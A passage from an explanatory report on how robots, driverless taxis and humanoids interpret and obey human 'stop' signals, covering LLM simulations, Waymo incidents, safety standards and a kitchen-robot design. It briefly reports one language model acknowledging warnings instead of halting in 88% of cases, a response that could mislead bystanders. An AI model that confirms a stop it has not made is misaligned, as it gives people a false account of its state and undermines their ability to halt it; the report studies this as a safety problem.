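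Steinberg and Gal used seven sets of background instructions, and only one treated the audio as trustworthy. The other six told the model to distrust what it heard, check it first or respond more cautiously, so the low rates don't mean that the models usually ignore such phrases. For the five phrases that most often caused a halt, the models halted in 67.6% of cases when the instructions treated audio as trustworthy and in 11.7% when the instructions called it unreliable.

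The cautious instructions reduced false stops but also made the models less responsive to real hazards. When told that audio was unreliable, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. This tradeoff is hard to avoid with instructions alone, because a real warning and a line from a film can produce the same transcript.

Some cautious responses could also mislead people. With the same instruction, one model, Qwen3-VL, acknowledged the warning instead of halting in 88% of its responses to those five phrases. Someone who hears a robot confirm a warning would reasonably expect it to stop.

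Telling the models to obey only registered voices didn't work well either. They still halted in 57.8% of cases because they had only text and couldn't compare voices. To treat speakers differently, a robot has to identify them from the audio, before transcription.

### Whose "stop" should count

The simplest rule lets anyone stop the robot, because a visitor may notice the danger first and the owner may be out of the room or unable to speak. The rule is also easy to predict, since a stranger can't know whose voice the robot has stored. Identifying the speaker also takes time, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 50 cm in an extra half second. A voice check set up with calm speech could also fail when the owner screams. *VoiceGuard* seems to follow this rule, since its detector reacts to the word and Xiao and Cossovich describe no check on who said it.

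Their paper also contains the main argument against it, which is that the microphone picks up caregivers' speech as easily as the user's. It also picks up every other sound in the room. "Stop" may be heard on television several times an evening, children shout it in games, and some people will enjoy using it to make a robot freeze. If this happens often enough, the owner may turn the feature off, and then nobody could stop the robot by voice. Where halting is itself harmful, a single "stop" from a stranger or a television could hurt someone.

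The earlier thresholds for halting help to show how many false stops a robot should tolerate. The threshold for the arm with the pan was 1.7%, so it should obey every "stop" as long as there are fewer than about 57 false ones for each real one. Most kitchens could probably meet that condition even with the television on. The threshold for the robot supporting a patient was 55%, so it should ask before halting unless real stops outnumber false ones by about five to four.

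A child's "stop" is the hardest case. A robot arm working near a hot pan should obey it, even if most such stops turn out to be part of a game, because the child may be the person in danger and a needless halt does little harm. A toddler may still be too young to have an off switch for a self-driving car.

Speech from a television is different because it is never addressed to the robot. A robot that can tell where a sound came from could give less weight to anything it hears from the direction of the screen. It shouldn't ignore those sounds completely, since a person might be standing there, so it could slow down and look for one.

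Restarting can have a stricter rule than stopping. On Sangchai and colleagues' arm, "OKAY" ends the halt, and they describe no check on who says it. If only the operator could restart the robot, a bystander could still stop it, and the delay would rarely matter once the robot was in a safe state. The operator could also find out why someone called "stop" before the pan moves again.

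## Reports from the street: robotaxis, emergency crews and humanoids

On public roads, the law largely determines whose "stop" counts. Police officers, traffic guards and road workers can halt traffic or wave drivers through a red light, and everyone must obey them, including robotaxis.

Driverless taxis (robotaxis) have probably produced the largest field record of robots receiving urgent signals from people. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Any of these cars can meet a fire engine or an officer directing traffic. The people signaling to them are often in a real hurry, unlike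 the participants in the experiments. But the record consists mostly of complaints, bystanders' videos and news reports, so it contains many failures and few successes.

### How a robotaxi handles a signal

The car's software has to interpret the signal first. Waymo (2024) says its cars detect emergency vehicles and sirens and respond to hand signals in real time.

If the car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can request help from a remote human assistant, who offers guidance but doesn't steer. The software stays in control throughout and doesn't rely solely on the assistant's input, according to Waymo (2025). In January 2026, an assistant wrongly told a car in Austin, Texas, that it could pass a school bus, according to a preliminary federal report described by the Texas Tribune (2026).

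About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That may be enough when cars need help one at a time, but an emergency can confuse many at once. The assistants respond to requests from the car, so a bystander can't reach one by shouting at the car, but a police officer can contact the company by scanning a code on its side.

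When the software determines that the car can't continue safely, the car enters a minimal risk condition. It typically slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026, *When Stopping Fails*). If it then can't leave by itself, somebody may have to get in and drive it away.

### Recognising who is in charge

Human drivers recognise authority from uniforms, flashing lights, barricades and eye contact. Software that only classifies gestures can't recognise it, because a wave from a police officer looks much like a wave from a helpful pedestrian. Tandon and colleagues propose that the software estimate separately what a gesture means and whether the person is entitled to give it, and pass both estimates to the route planner.

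The signal should determine how much evidence of a person's authority the car needs. Like the robot arm in the kitchen, a car can usually accept "stop" from almost anyone. But obeying a stranger in ordinary clothes who waves it through a red light could cause a crash, so the car should require strong evidence of authority before it breaks a traffic rule.

An officer's authority also continues after the gesture ends. A human driver knows that a traffic stop isn't over just because the officer walks away. In one incident that Tandon and colleagues list, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car in 2022 because its headlights were off at night. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on.

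First responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) told an Austin city council committee in April 2026 that driverless cars usually obeyed traffic signals but had several times ignored an officer directing traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

### When stopping does harm

The minimal risk condition is based on the idea that a car is less likely to hit anything if it moves less. Tandon and colleagues accept this for a failed sensor or a mechanical fault, but they object that it also depends on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary car. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station reduces its own risk of a collision while increasing the danger to whoever is waiting for the fire engine.

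They support this with 11 entries taken from news reports, city documents and a California legislature hearing, and label each with the part of the system they think failed. Perception means detecting and recognising things, planning means choosing a path, and control means following it. The last column, which is not part of their scheme, separates vehicles that stood in the way from those that moved when they should have stayed still.

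| Incident | Label in the review | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Car moved forward during a police stop | Control | Moved |
| Delivery robot blocked a fire engine | Perception and planning | Stood |
| Cars stopped suddenly in traffic | Control and planning | Stood |
| Car blocked emergency vehicles heading to a mass shooting (reported in 2024) | Control and planning | Stood |
| Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires | Perception | Moved |
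| Car drove away from officers during a vehicle stop | Perception and control | Moved |
| Car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit | Perception and control | Moved |
| Cars repeatedly stopped in San Francisco traffic lanes | Control and planning | Stood |
| Cars pulled over in a storm and partly blocked traffic | Planning | Stood |
| About ten cars stopped at once in one San Francisco neighbourhood | Control | Stood |
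| Car blocked an ambulance near the 2026 Austin shooting | Perception and planning | Stood |

Seven of the 11 entries fit the argument about stopping. The other four are closer to failures to stop, so a car that stopped less readily might have made them worse. The case of the dragged pedestrian is especially unclear. Tandon and colleagues say in their text that the car did more harm by stopping suddenly with the person pinned under a tyre, but in their table they say it dragged the pedestrian, which means it was moving.

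The list shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues don't explain how they chose the incidents, and five of the 11 come from a single hearing in April 2024. They call the list a small sample, though they also say it is meant to be representative. It leaves out every case in which a car stopped and nothing bad followed, and some of those stops may have prevented a crash.

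The labels are also uncertain because Tandon and colleagues worked from public accounts, not the cars' internal records. The Austin ambulance case, which they label a failure of perception and planning, shows how hard it is to assign a cause from such accounts.

### The ambulance in Austin

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire at a bar in Austin's nightlife district. Soon afterwards, somebody nearby ordered a Waymo. A bystander's video shows the car stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it flashing its lights. "Waymo! Come on! Go!" a woman shouts. A man suggests they need to get into the car.

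A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the code on the car. Axios reports that he took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat and nearly another minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. Natario (2026) reports in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* that he told the operator the car needed to move. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

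The ambulance took another route. Robert Luckritz, head of the local ambulance service, said crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and more than 20 units responded in all. He said he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient.

The car therefore received at least three signals: the ambulance's lights, the shouts of bystanders and the officer's instructions. No account suggests that the shouts had any effect. Waymo gave two slightly different explanations of how the car responded to the ambulance. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the company says that the car began a U-turn because the road was blocked, then "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared partway through. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, it says that the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way for the ambulance.

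In both versions the car had apparently detected the ambulance, which makes a failure of perception less likely. Yielding normally means stopping or moving aside so that the other vehicle can pass. But a car that stops sideways across the road blocks the other vehicle, so the useful response would have been to finish the turn. If that is what went wrong, better ambulance detection would not have helped, and the error resembled those in the *SafeGesture* test, where models often identified a gesture correctly but chose the wrong response.

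This is a guess based on two short statements. The review implies that the car entered a minimal risk condition, but the car may have only paused during an ordinary manoeuvre. Waymo gave city and state officials a detailed, confidential account and said it would improve its emergency response procedures. It sent nobody to the council committee's meeting in April.

Police body-camera video of a similar incident in Dallas shows a deputy constable driving away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

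### The fire engine in Austin

On 14 September 2026, another empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin Fire Department engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its emergency lights flashing, according to the car-news site AutoSpies. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed the slow stand-off.

The signals were the lights, the noise and a large vehicle pointing at the space the car occupied. AutoSpies does not say how long the engine waited, which step failed, or how Waymo explained it. The software may have missed the engine, or it may have detected the engine but not recognized that it needed to turn into the driveway. A car that makes room for a fire engine to drive past can still block one that needs to turn. On this evidence, the case adds little more than a second Austin example from the same year.

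### The traffic break in San Francisco

A robotaxi made the opposite mistake on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November 2026. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic and hold it behind their patrol cars so that debris can be cleared from the motorway. A Waymo came up to the line of waiting cars, edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. An officer swerved into the gap to close it.

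Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked the Waymo with their cars and that, according to the Highway Patrol, it "ultimately complied". This doesn't show that the software understood the order, because a car that avoids collisions will stay behind a patrol car that has filled the only gap, whether or not its software recognises the police.

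The signal was the position and movement of the patrol cars, so a program that reads hand signals would have had no gesture to detect. Waymo's software may have classified the cars as slow vehicles to overtake, or recognised them as police and still planned a way round. The hesitation fits both explanations. At the time, the Highway Patrol had not been in contact with Waymo, and the company had not answered NBC Bay Area's questions.

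Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV cited the traffic break, but it found an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, as three had done on 5 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them. The company's statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions the construction zones but not the police.

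Passengers also need a way to signal to the car. In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove into a freeway construction zone and accelerated, with police behind it. He told CBS News, in *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, that nobody at the company was picking up, they couldn't open the door and there was nothing they could do. He estimated that the car sped up for about 20 seconds and was going at 70 miles per hour, which would mean it covered up to 600 metres. A Waymo representative spoke to them only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over. This is one frightened passenger's account, but in it the people most at risk had no working way to tell the car to stop.

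### Successes that nobody has counted

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, examined Waymo's programme for first responders in 2024 and took part in tests on a closed course. According to Waymo, the tests confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. In a further audit in 2025, TÜV SÜD spent several days at Waymo's remote assistance operation and found that it followed industry best practice.

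These reviews are evidence that the cars can respond to an officer under favourable conditions. Waymo's summaries don't give the number of trials, the gestures used or the success rate. An officer on a closed course also knows that the car is being tested and probably signals clearly. Even if a company follows every recommended procedure for training police and answering their calls, its cars can still misjudge a U-turn.

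Waymo says on its *First Responders* page that it has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies. The training teaches people what to do when a car gets stuck, but the count doesn't show how many emergencies the cars handled well. After the Austin shooting, Waymo said that its cars smoothly navigate encounters with emergency vehicles at all hours. That may well be true of the great majority of encounters, but the company gave no figures.

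Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Potter. If accurate, that is a strong argument for the cars overall, but crash statistics don't include cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that the city of Austin has listed 172 complaints about Waymo since July 2024 and classed about 58 of them as safety issues. The list includes only what residents and city departments reported, and it mixes near misses and blocked traffic with cases of cars ignoring officers. Such counts vary greatly by source. For 2024, the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, while federal figures showed nearly two dozen, according to the Texas Tribune.

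Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of encounters. Suppose that 50 complaints (an invented figure) were real failures to respond to an officer or an emergency vehicle. The cars would have failed 5% of the time if they had 1,000 such encounters, but 0.05% of the time if they had 100,000. Those rates would justify very different responses.

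Matching the cars' positions against police and ambulance dispatch records, then checking the video from a random sample of the matches, would be better than having the cars log each siren or officer they detect. Those logs would leave out the encounters that matter most, in which the software fails to detect the siren or officer. It would also be useful to do the same for human drivers, who block ambulances too.

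### What regulators now require

On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent an open letter to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) describes "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with first responders by driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency rejects the defence that emergencies are rare "edge cases" and calls the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system lacks something it needs.

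In the letter, NHTSA asks developers to focus on the problem and says it will meet with them by the end of the month. It threatens enforcement but sets no performance standard or deadline for a fix. It doesn't say how many incidents there have been, so the pattern is clear only in the sense that NHTSA has seen several examples.

California requires autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car manually. Police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules, which were adopted in April. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

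Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can also order cars out of an area electronically by sending an emergency geofencing message. The message can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and its other cars may not enter until the emergency is over.

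These rules replace a signal that a car has to interpret with an electronic order. The car can receive the order even if its cameras can't see the officer's arm, and the channel identifies the sender more reliably than a uniform does. But somebody has to send the order, and an officer dealing with a shooting may not have time, though a dispatcher might.

California's rules don't apply in Texas, but the Austin ambulance case suggests what they could achieve. The 30-second limit would have changed little, since the officer got into the car within about that time and then needed almost another minute to move it. Two minutes is also long compared with an episode that lasted less than three. An order sent as soon as the shooting was reported would have been more useful, because it could have kept the car from going there to pick up a passenger.

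The traffic break is a harder case because the patrol cars and the traffic behind them were moving along the freeway, so no fixed address or intersection would have described the area to avoid. The officers also had no contact with Waymo. For brief, improvised orders like this one, the car still has to recognise what the police are doing.

Texas relies more on companies' own assurances. Since 28 May 2026, anyone who operates driverless vehicles commercially needs state authorisation, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Applicants certify, among other things, that their vehicles comply with traffic laws, carry a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails (Texas DMV, 2026). They must also give the state a plan for how emergency crews should interact with the vehicles.

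The requirement for a minimal risk condition is sensible for a broken sensor, but it does nothing about a working car that stops in front of an ambulance. A company could meet it with the behaviour that Tandon and colleagues criticise. The Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) also announced a public complaints process, which should produce more reports of failures but no count of encounters. California's rules go a little further by requiring companies to report immobilised vehicles and miles driven, so its DMV can work out how often cars get stuck per mile, though not how often they fail when an officer signals.

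### Two humanoids on video

There is much less field evidence on humanoid robots, and some of it is short videos that spread because the robot seemed to react like a person.

One evening in March 2026, a 70-year-old woman in Macau stopped on the street to look at her phone, turned round and found a humanoid robot, a Unitree G1 about four feet tall, standing behind her. In a video of the encounter, she shouts at it in Cantonese that it is making her heart race, and the robot raises its arms. Police officers then lead it away, and people online joked that the police had arrested it.

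A 50-year-old man was operating the robot remotely, Arora (2026) reports, though someone who saw only the video might conclude that the robot had detected her distress and answered with a gesture of surrender or apology. The operator told the authorities that the robot had stopped because she was in its way and it couldn't get past. The robot hadn't touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital for a check-up. The police told the operator to be more careful.

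The scene was in effect an accidental Wizard-of-Oz study, so it isn't evidence of how a G1 interprets a shout. It also doesn't show how the operator interpreted the shout, because Arora doesn't say whether he raised the arms in response to her.

In the second video, from a shop in Russia in September 2026, a customer pushes a humanoid robot, which staggers and stops for a moment. Then it moves toward him, swinging its arms and legs, until staff and other customers wrestle it to the floor. Some viewers described this as revenge. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức cautions against that reading and notes that the robot's model, its operator and the official cause are unknown. There were no reports of injuries.

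Kiến Thức suggests that the robot may have been trying to regain its balance. When someone pushes a humanoid, it steps and swings its arms to bring its weight back over its feet. If the software misjudged the direction, those steps could have carried the robot into the customer. The video is also consistent with a remote operator controlling the robot or a recorded routine resuming after the push.

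It also can't show whether anyone tried to stop the robot by voice or with a button before grabbing it, or whether cutting the power would have been safe, since the robot needs power to stay upright. An investigator would need the robot's log of commands and joint movements, and would need to know whether a person was controlling it at the time.

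## Standards, law and design: making the response predictable

A response is predictable if the person giving the signal can correctly anticipate it. For example, factory machines have for decades had a red button that stops them no matter who presses it or why.

### A button that needs no interpretation

ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015), sets out the principles for this button. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action. The function has to work at all times, override everything else the machine is doing, and last until somebody resets it by hand. Resetting it only allows a restart, so releasing the button can't set the machine moving.

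The standard also requires that people be able to decide to press the button without having to think about what the stop will do. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how hard the machine brakes, the order in which its parts shut down and which parts keep working (a magnetic clamp may have to stay on so that it doesn't drop its load). With a button, the robot no longer has to estimate how likely it is that somebody wants it to stop, which it had to do in the earlier calculations.

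IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

| Category | What the machine does | Arm carrying a pan | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power at once | Stops abruptly and may spill | Falls |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts power | Stops smoothly, but the gripper must hold on without power | Must first reach a posture it can keep without power |
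| 2 | Brakes and keeps power on | Stops smoothly and goes on holding the pan | Goes on balancing |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, according to the trade magazine Control Design, and it shouldn't create new hazards such as upsetting a load. Category 2 is presumably ruled out because it leaves the motor powered, so a fault could still make it move.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, distinguishes the emergency stop from the protective stop, which a safety sensor triggers when, for example, someone walks through a light beam. But the scope of the first part of the current edition excludes robots that the public can reach, including service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025), so the kitchen robot would need other rules.

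### Why a spoken "stop" can't replace the button

A spoken or gestured stop almost certainly doesn't qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850, though this is an inference, because the standard's definitions don't mention speech or gestures. Saying "stop" meets the requirement for a single human action. But the standard also requires a "manually actuated control device", and neither speaking nor raising a palm operates a device by hand. Resetting is also a problem, because a person resets an emergency stop by disengaging the device, and a spoken or gestured stop has no device to disengage.

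European law supports the same conclusion. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires emergency stop devices to be clearly visible and quickly accessible. Engaging one must also always trigger a stop command. A speech detector can't meet that condition, because it can miss a clearly spoken "stop". Even the best result among the spoken-stop trials, 30 halts out of 30, was compatible with missing almost one stop in ten.

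More trials would narrow that range, but they wouldn't remove the underlying difference. Engineers grade safety circuits by performance level, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that one humanoid's safety controller meets level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can estimate that rate for switches and relays from how often the parts fail, but a speech recogniser can transcribe a scream as the wrong word even when it is working as designed.

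A manufacturer could still claim that its learned stop detector performs a safety function. If the detector has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the regulation would then put it in a stricter class and require an outside body to assess it. It's less clear whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

A spoken stop can still be useful, because a person with both hands full can't press a button. The regulation treats emergency stop devices as a backup to other protection, and a spoken stop can be another backup. Each emergency stop device has a defined span of control, the part of the machinery that it stops, but a shouted "stop" doesn't, so in a kitchen with two robots the designer has to decide whether both should halt. They probably should, as long as halting does little harm.

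### A robot that falls when the power goes

Cutting the power is the traditional way to make a machine safe. A robot arm bolted to a worktop can stay in place when this happens, but a two-legged robot falls because it has to keep adjusting its joints to balance.

The humanoid Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, uses a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency stop button, the actuators keep their power long enough for the robot to stop gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. In 2025 Agility Robotics announced emergency stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless handheld controller. The wireless button lets a person switch off a malfunctioning humanoid without approaching it.

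Digit 5 also reacts before anyone presses a button. Agility Robotics unveiled the robot on 15 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Its sensors detect people, and it can step aside, stand still or sit down. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it tends to move away or wait when someone is at a distance, and may fold its legs and sit when someone comes very close. The company wanted graded reactions instead of an on/off switch that leaves the robot needing a restart.

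Sitting is a sensible safe state for a robot nearly 1.8 metres tall that can lift 23 kg. A seated robot has less far to fall, so cutting its power afterwards should do less harm. But sitting down takes time and is itself a movement close to a person. Digit 5 also sits because it detects somebody nearby, not because it is told to stop, so its behaviour is evidence about safe postures rather than responses to commands. The company has demonstrated the behaviour in a promotional video. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) jokingly describes the robot in the video as cowering and dropping to its knees, but a worker seeing this for the first time might think the robot had a fault and step closer to help.

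Existing standards leave a gap for self-balancing robots at industrial sites. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap by covering robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs or wheels they have.

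The standard is still a draft. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, meaning consultation on a committee draft has begun, and in September 2026 TecnoAndroid reported that ISO's member countries still had to vote on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association, said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. She expected publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026). The German standards body DIN also lists a planned European version.

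Even when it comes out, the standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out, not to homes or streets. It also excludes robots whose movement is entirely under remote control, so the humanoid that startled the woman in Macau would fall outside it for at least one of these reasons and perhaps both. Standards lag behind the technology more widely, according to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), which reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

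### What European law will require

Annex III, section 1.1.6(g), of the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately". It gives words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement as examples. The machine must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it plans to do and why.

This is probably the closest any law comes to requiring a predictable response, but it's weaker than it sounds because it appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing an operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and doesn't define what counts as adequate. Under another part of the annex, a manufacturer that can't meet an objective because of the state of the art has to come as close to it as possible.

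The two halves also protect different people. The machine must respond to "people", but it only has to explain its plans to "operators", whom the regulation defines as those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move it. A child in the kitchen would instead be an "exposed person", the regulation's term for anyone in a danger zone. A robot that showed its next move only on its owner's phone could satisfy the second half without informing the child.

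The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The EU amended it in July 2026 through a law simplifying its AI rules, but the date didn't change, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. That law moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the machinery rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Machines that manufacturers lawfully put on the market under the old rules before January 2027 can stay on sale.

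Home robots may be exempt from all of this, because the regulation doesn't apply to household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to qualify. It is less clear whether an arm that carries hot pans counts as a household appliance. Its designer could follow the machinery rules voluntarily, and several of them are useful in the kitchen.

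### Predictable motion and legible motion

A robot can communicate a planned action in words or lights, but people also judge what it will do from how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), by Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

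Their formulas assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, which could simply be its length. Then

predictability ∝ exp(−C),

so the shortest path is the most predictable. For legibility, the observer watches the first part of the movement and asks which goal it would make sense for. If every goal is equally likely at the start,

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(V_start − V_now),

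where V_start is the cost of the best route to that goal from the starting point and V_now is its cost from where the robot is now. A goal becomes more likely as the robot makes progress toward it. The legibility of a path is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with early moments counting for more.

Suppose the gripper is taking the pan to the counter. It starts 60 cm back from a worktop, facing the midpoint between the counter on the left and a lit burner on the right, which are 40 cm apart. Each 10 cm of path adds a penalty of 1. These numbers are invented.

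| | Straight path | Path that swings left first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "counter" after moving 15 cm forward | 60% | 76% |
| Probability of "counter" after moving 30 cm forward | 75% | 88% |
| Length of path | 63 cm | 67 cm |

The swing makes the goal clear earlier, so it is more legible. It is also 4 cm longer and only about 69% as predictable by the first formula. Someone who told the robot to use the counter would expect a straight line and might wonder why the pan was veering off, but a person who had just walked in would find the swing more helpful.

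Dragan and colleagues tested this with online participants who watched videos of a dot, a robot or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some rated how well a movement matched their expectations, and others stopped the video once they thought they knew the goal. The direct path generally matched expectations better, but people recognised the goal sooner from the exaggerated one. There were only two possible goals and nobody was in danger, so the experiment is better evidence for the distinction than for how large the effect would be in a busy kitchen.

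Exaggeration also has a limit. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa restricted how far a path could depart from the expected one, because a robot that swings too wide no longer appears to be heading for either object. Safety is a more basic limit in the kitchen, where a robot swinging wide to the left could hit a child who may be standing there.

Neither property quite covers what a person shouting "stop" at a robot needs, which is to predict the robot's movement from their own signal. Dragan and colleagues had people infer a goal from a movement instead, and there is little evidence on how well people predict a robot's response to their own commands. Liu and colleagues and Xiao and Cossovich measured whether their robots halted, not whether people expected them to. The left-right mistakes with Spot are the closest evidence, because each one was in effect a wrong prediction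 of which way the robot would turn.

An experimenter could easily test directly whether people can predict a robot's response by pausing the robot just after the signal, asking the person what it will do next, and comparing the answer with what it then does. Tandon and colleagues describe a related proposal for road vehicles, the draft standard IEEE P3474. It would use representative scenes, such as an unclear right of way, to measure whether people find an automated vehicle's decisions understandable and predictable.

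### From signal to response in one kitchen

The design below is for a wheeled, one-armed robot that carries hot pans in a home. The robot stays upright and its gripper stays closed even without power. The operator is any adult whose voice the household has registered. Nobody has tested the design as a whole, but each row is based on a rule or a finding.

| Signal | Immediate action | Acknowledgement | Condition for resuming |
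|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | Brakes, then cuts power to the motors | Button stays down and a red light comes on | Someone releases the button, then gives a separate start command |
| "Stop", from anyone | Brakes and holds still, with power on | Says "stopped" once the joints are still | Operator gives a new instruction or says "carry on" |
| Raised palm, while the robot is moving a load | Brakes and holds still, with power on | Says "stopped" and asks whether to carry on | Operator says "carry on"; lowering the hand is not enough |
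| "Wait", from anyone | Brakes and holds still, with power on | Says "waiting" and names the paused task | Operator says "carry on"; the robot checks that the path is clear, then continues the same task |
| Unclear shout | Slows to 0.25 m/s | Sounds a short tone | Five seconds without another signal and nobody close by; a second shout counts as "stop" |

The emergency stop button follows ISO 13850. Stop category 1 suits it better than category 0 because an abrupt stop could throw hot oil out of the pan. The gripper has to stay closed because the Machinery Regulation does not allow anything a machine is holding to fall, even when the power fails.

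The robot detects "stop" on the device itself because *VoiceGuard* halted an arm this way about 0.2 seconds after the word. The power stays on so that the next instruction can move the pan away from whoever is in danger. The regulation allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Anyone can give the command because a needless halt with a pan does little harm. Similarly, the rules for machines with several control positions require that using one position lock out the others, except for stop controls.

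In the simulations by Steinberg and Gal, one model mostly acknowledged warnings without halting. The word "stopped" should therefore come from a program that reads the joint sensors, not from the language model, so that the robot can't say it before it has stopped. A person who doesn't hear the word then knows to reach for the button.

The robot does most of its interpretation when restarting. "OK" is a poor restart command, since people in the laundry experiment often said it in response to a mistake. "Carry on" is better, but a recogniser that drops a word could mistake "don't carry on" for it. So the robot names its next move ("pan to the counter") and waits a second or two before making it, which gives people time to object. The regulation similarly requires a warning signal before some machines start. The pause does little harm here, whereas a pause before stopping could be dangerous.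 To choose the move, the robot compares the new instruction with the interrupted one, as Bonial and colleagues recommend.

Because the robot's reaction to "stop" is fixed, an instruction such as "stop at the sink" would also halt it, and it would then state its plan and wait to hear "carry on". If people in kitchens talk like the SCOUT operators, about a third of all uses of "stop" would require this extra exchange. That would be annoying, and a designer might drop the confirmation when the robot was idle before the command.

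A raised palm is weaker evidence than the word. With the earlier numbers, a palm raised during a shout barely justifies halting, so the robot halts and also asks a question. The row applies only while the robot is moving a load, because *SafeGesture*'s answer key showed that the room alone is a poor guide to what a palm means. If the person was holding out a hand to take the pan, as in *GIVE*, halting delays the handover by a few seconds and may prevent a burn.

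"Wait" has its own row because "stop" can mean five things, including pause, and a separate word makes that meaning clear. The regulation would let an automatic machine restart by itself after a stoppage if this created no hazard. That's hard to guarantee with a hot pan, so the robot resumes only when told to. A two-word detector like *VoiceGuard*'s would need a third word, and someone would have to test how often "weight" triggered it by mistake.

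An unclear shout alone has only a 0.2% chance of being a stop, which was too low for asking or halting. But slowing down without asking anything is cheaper than either. Suppose it costs 0.05 when nobody wanted a stop, and cuts the cost of a real stop from 100 to 10. Slowing is then better than continuing when

100p > 10p + 0.05(1 − p),

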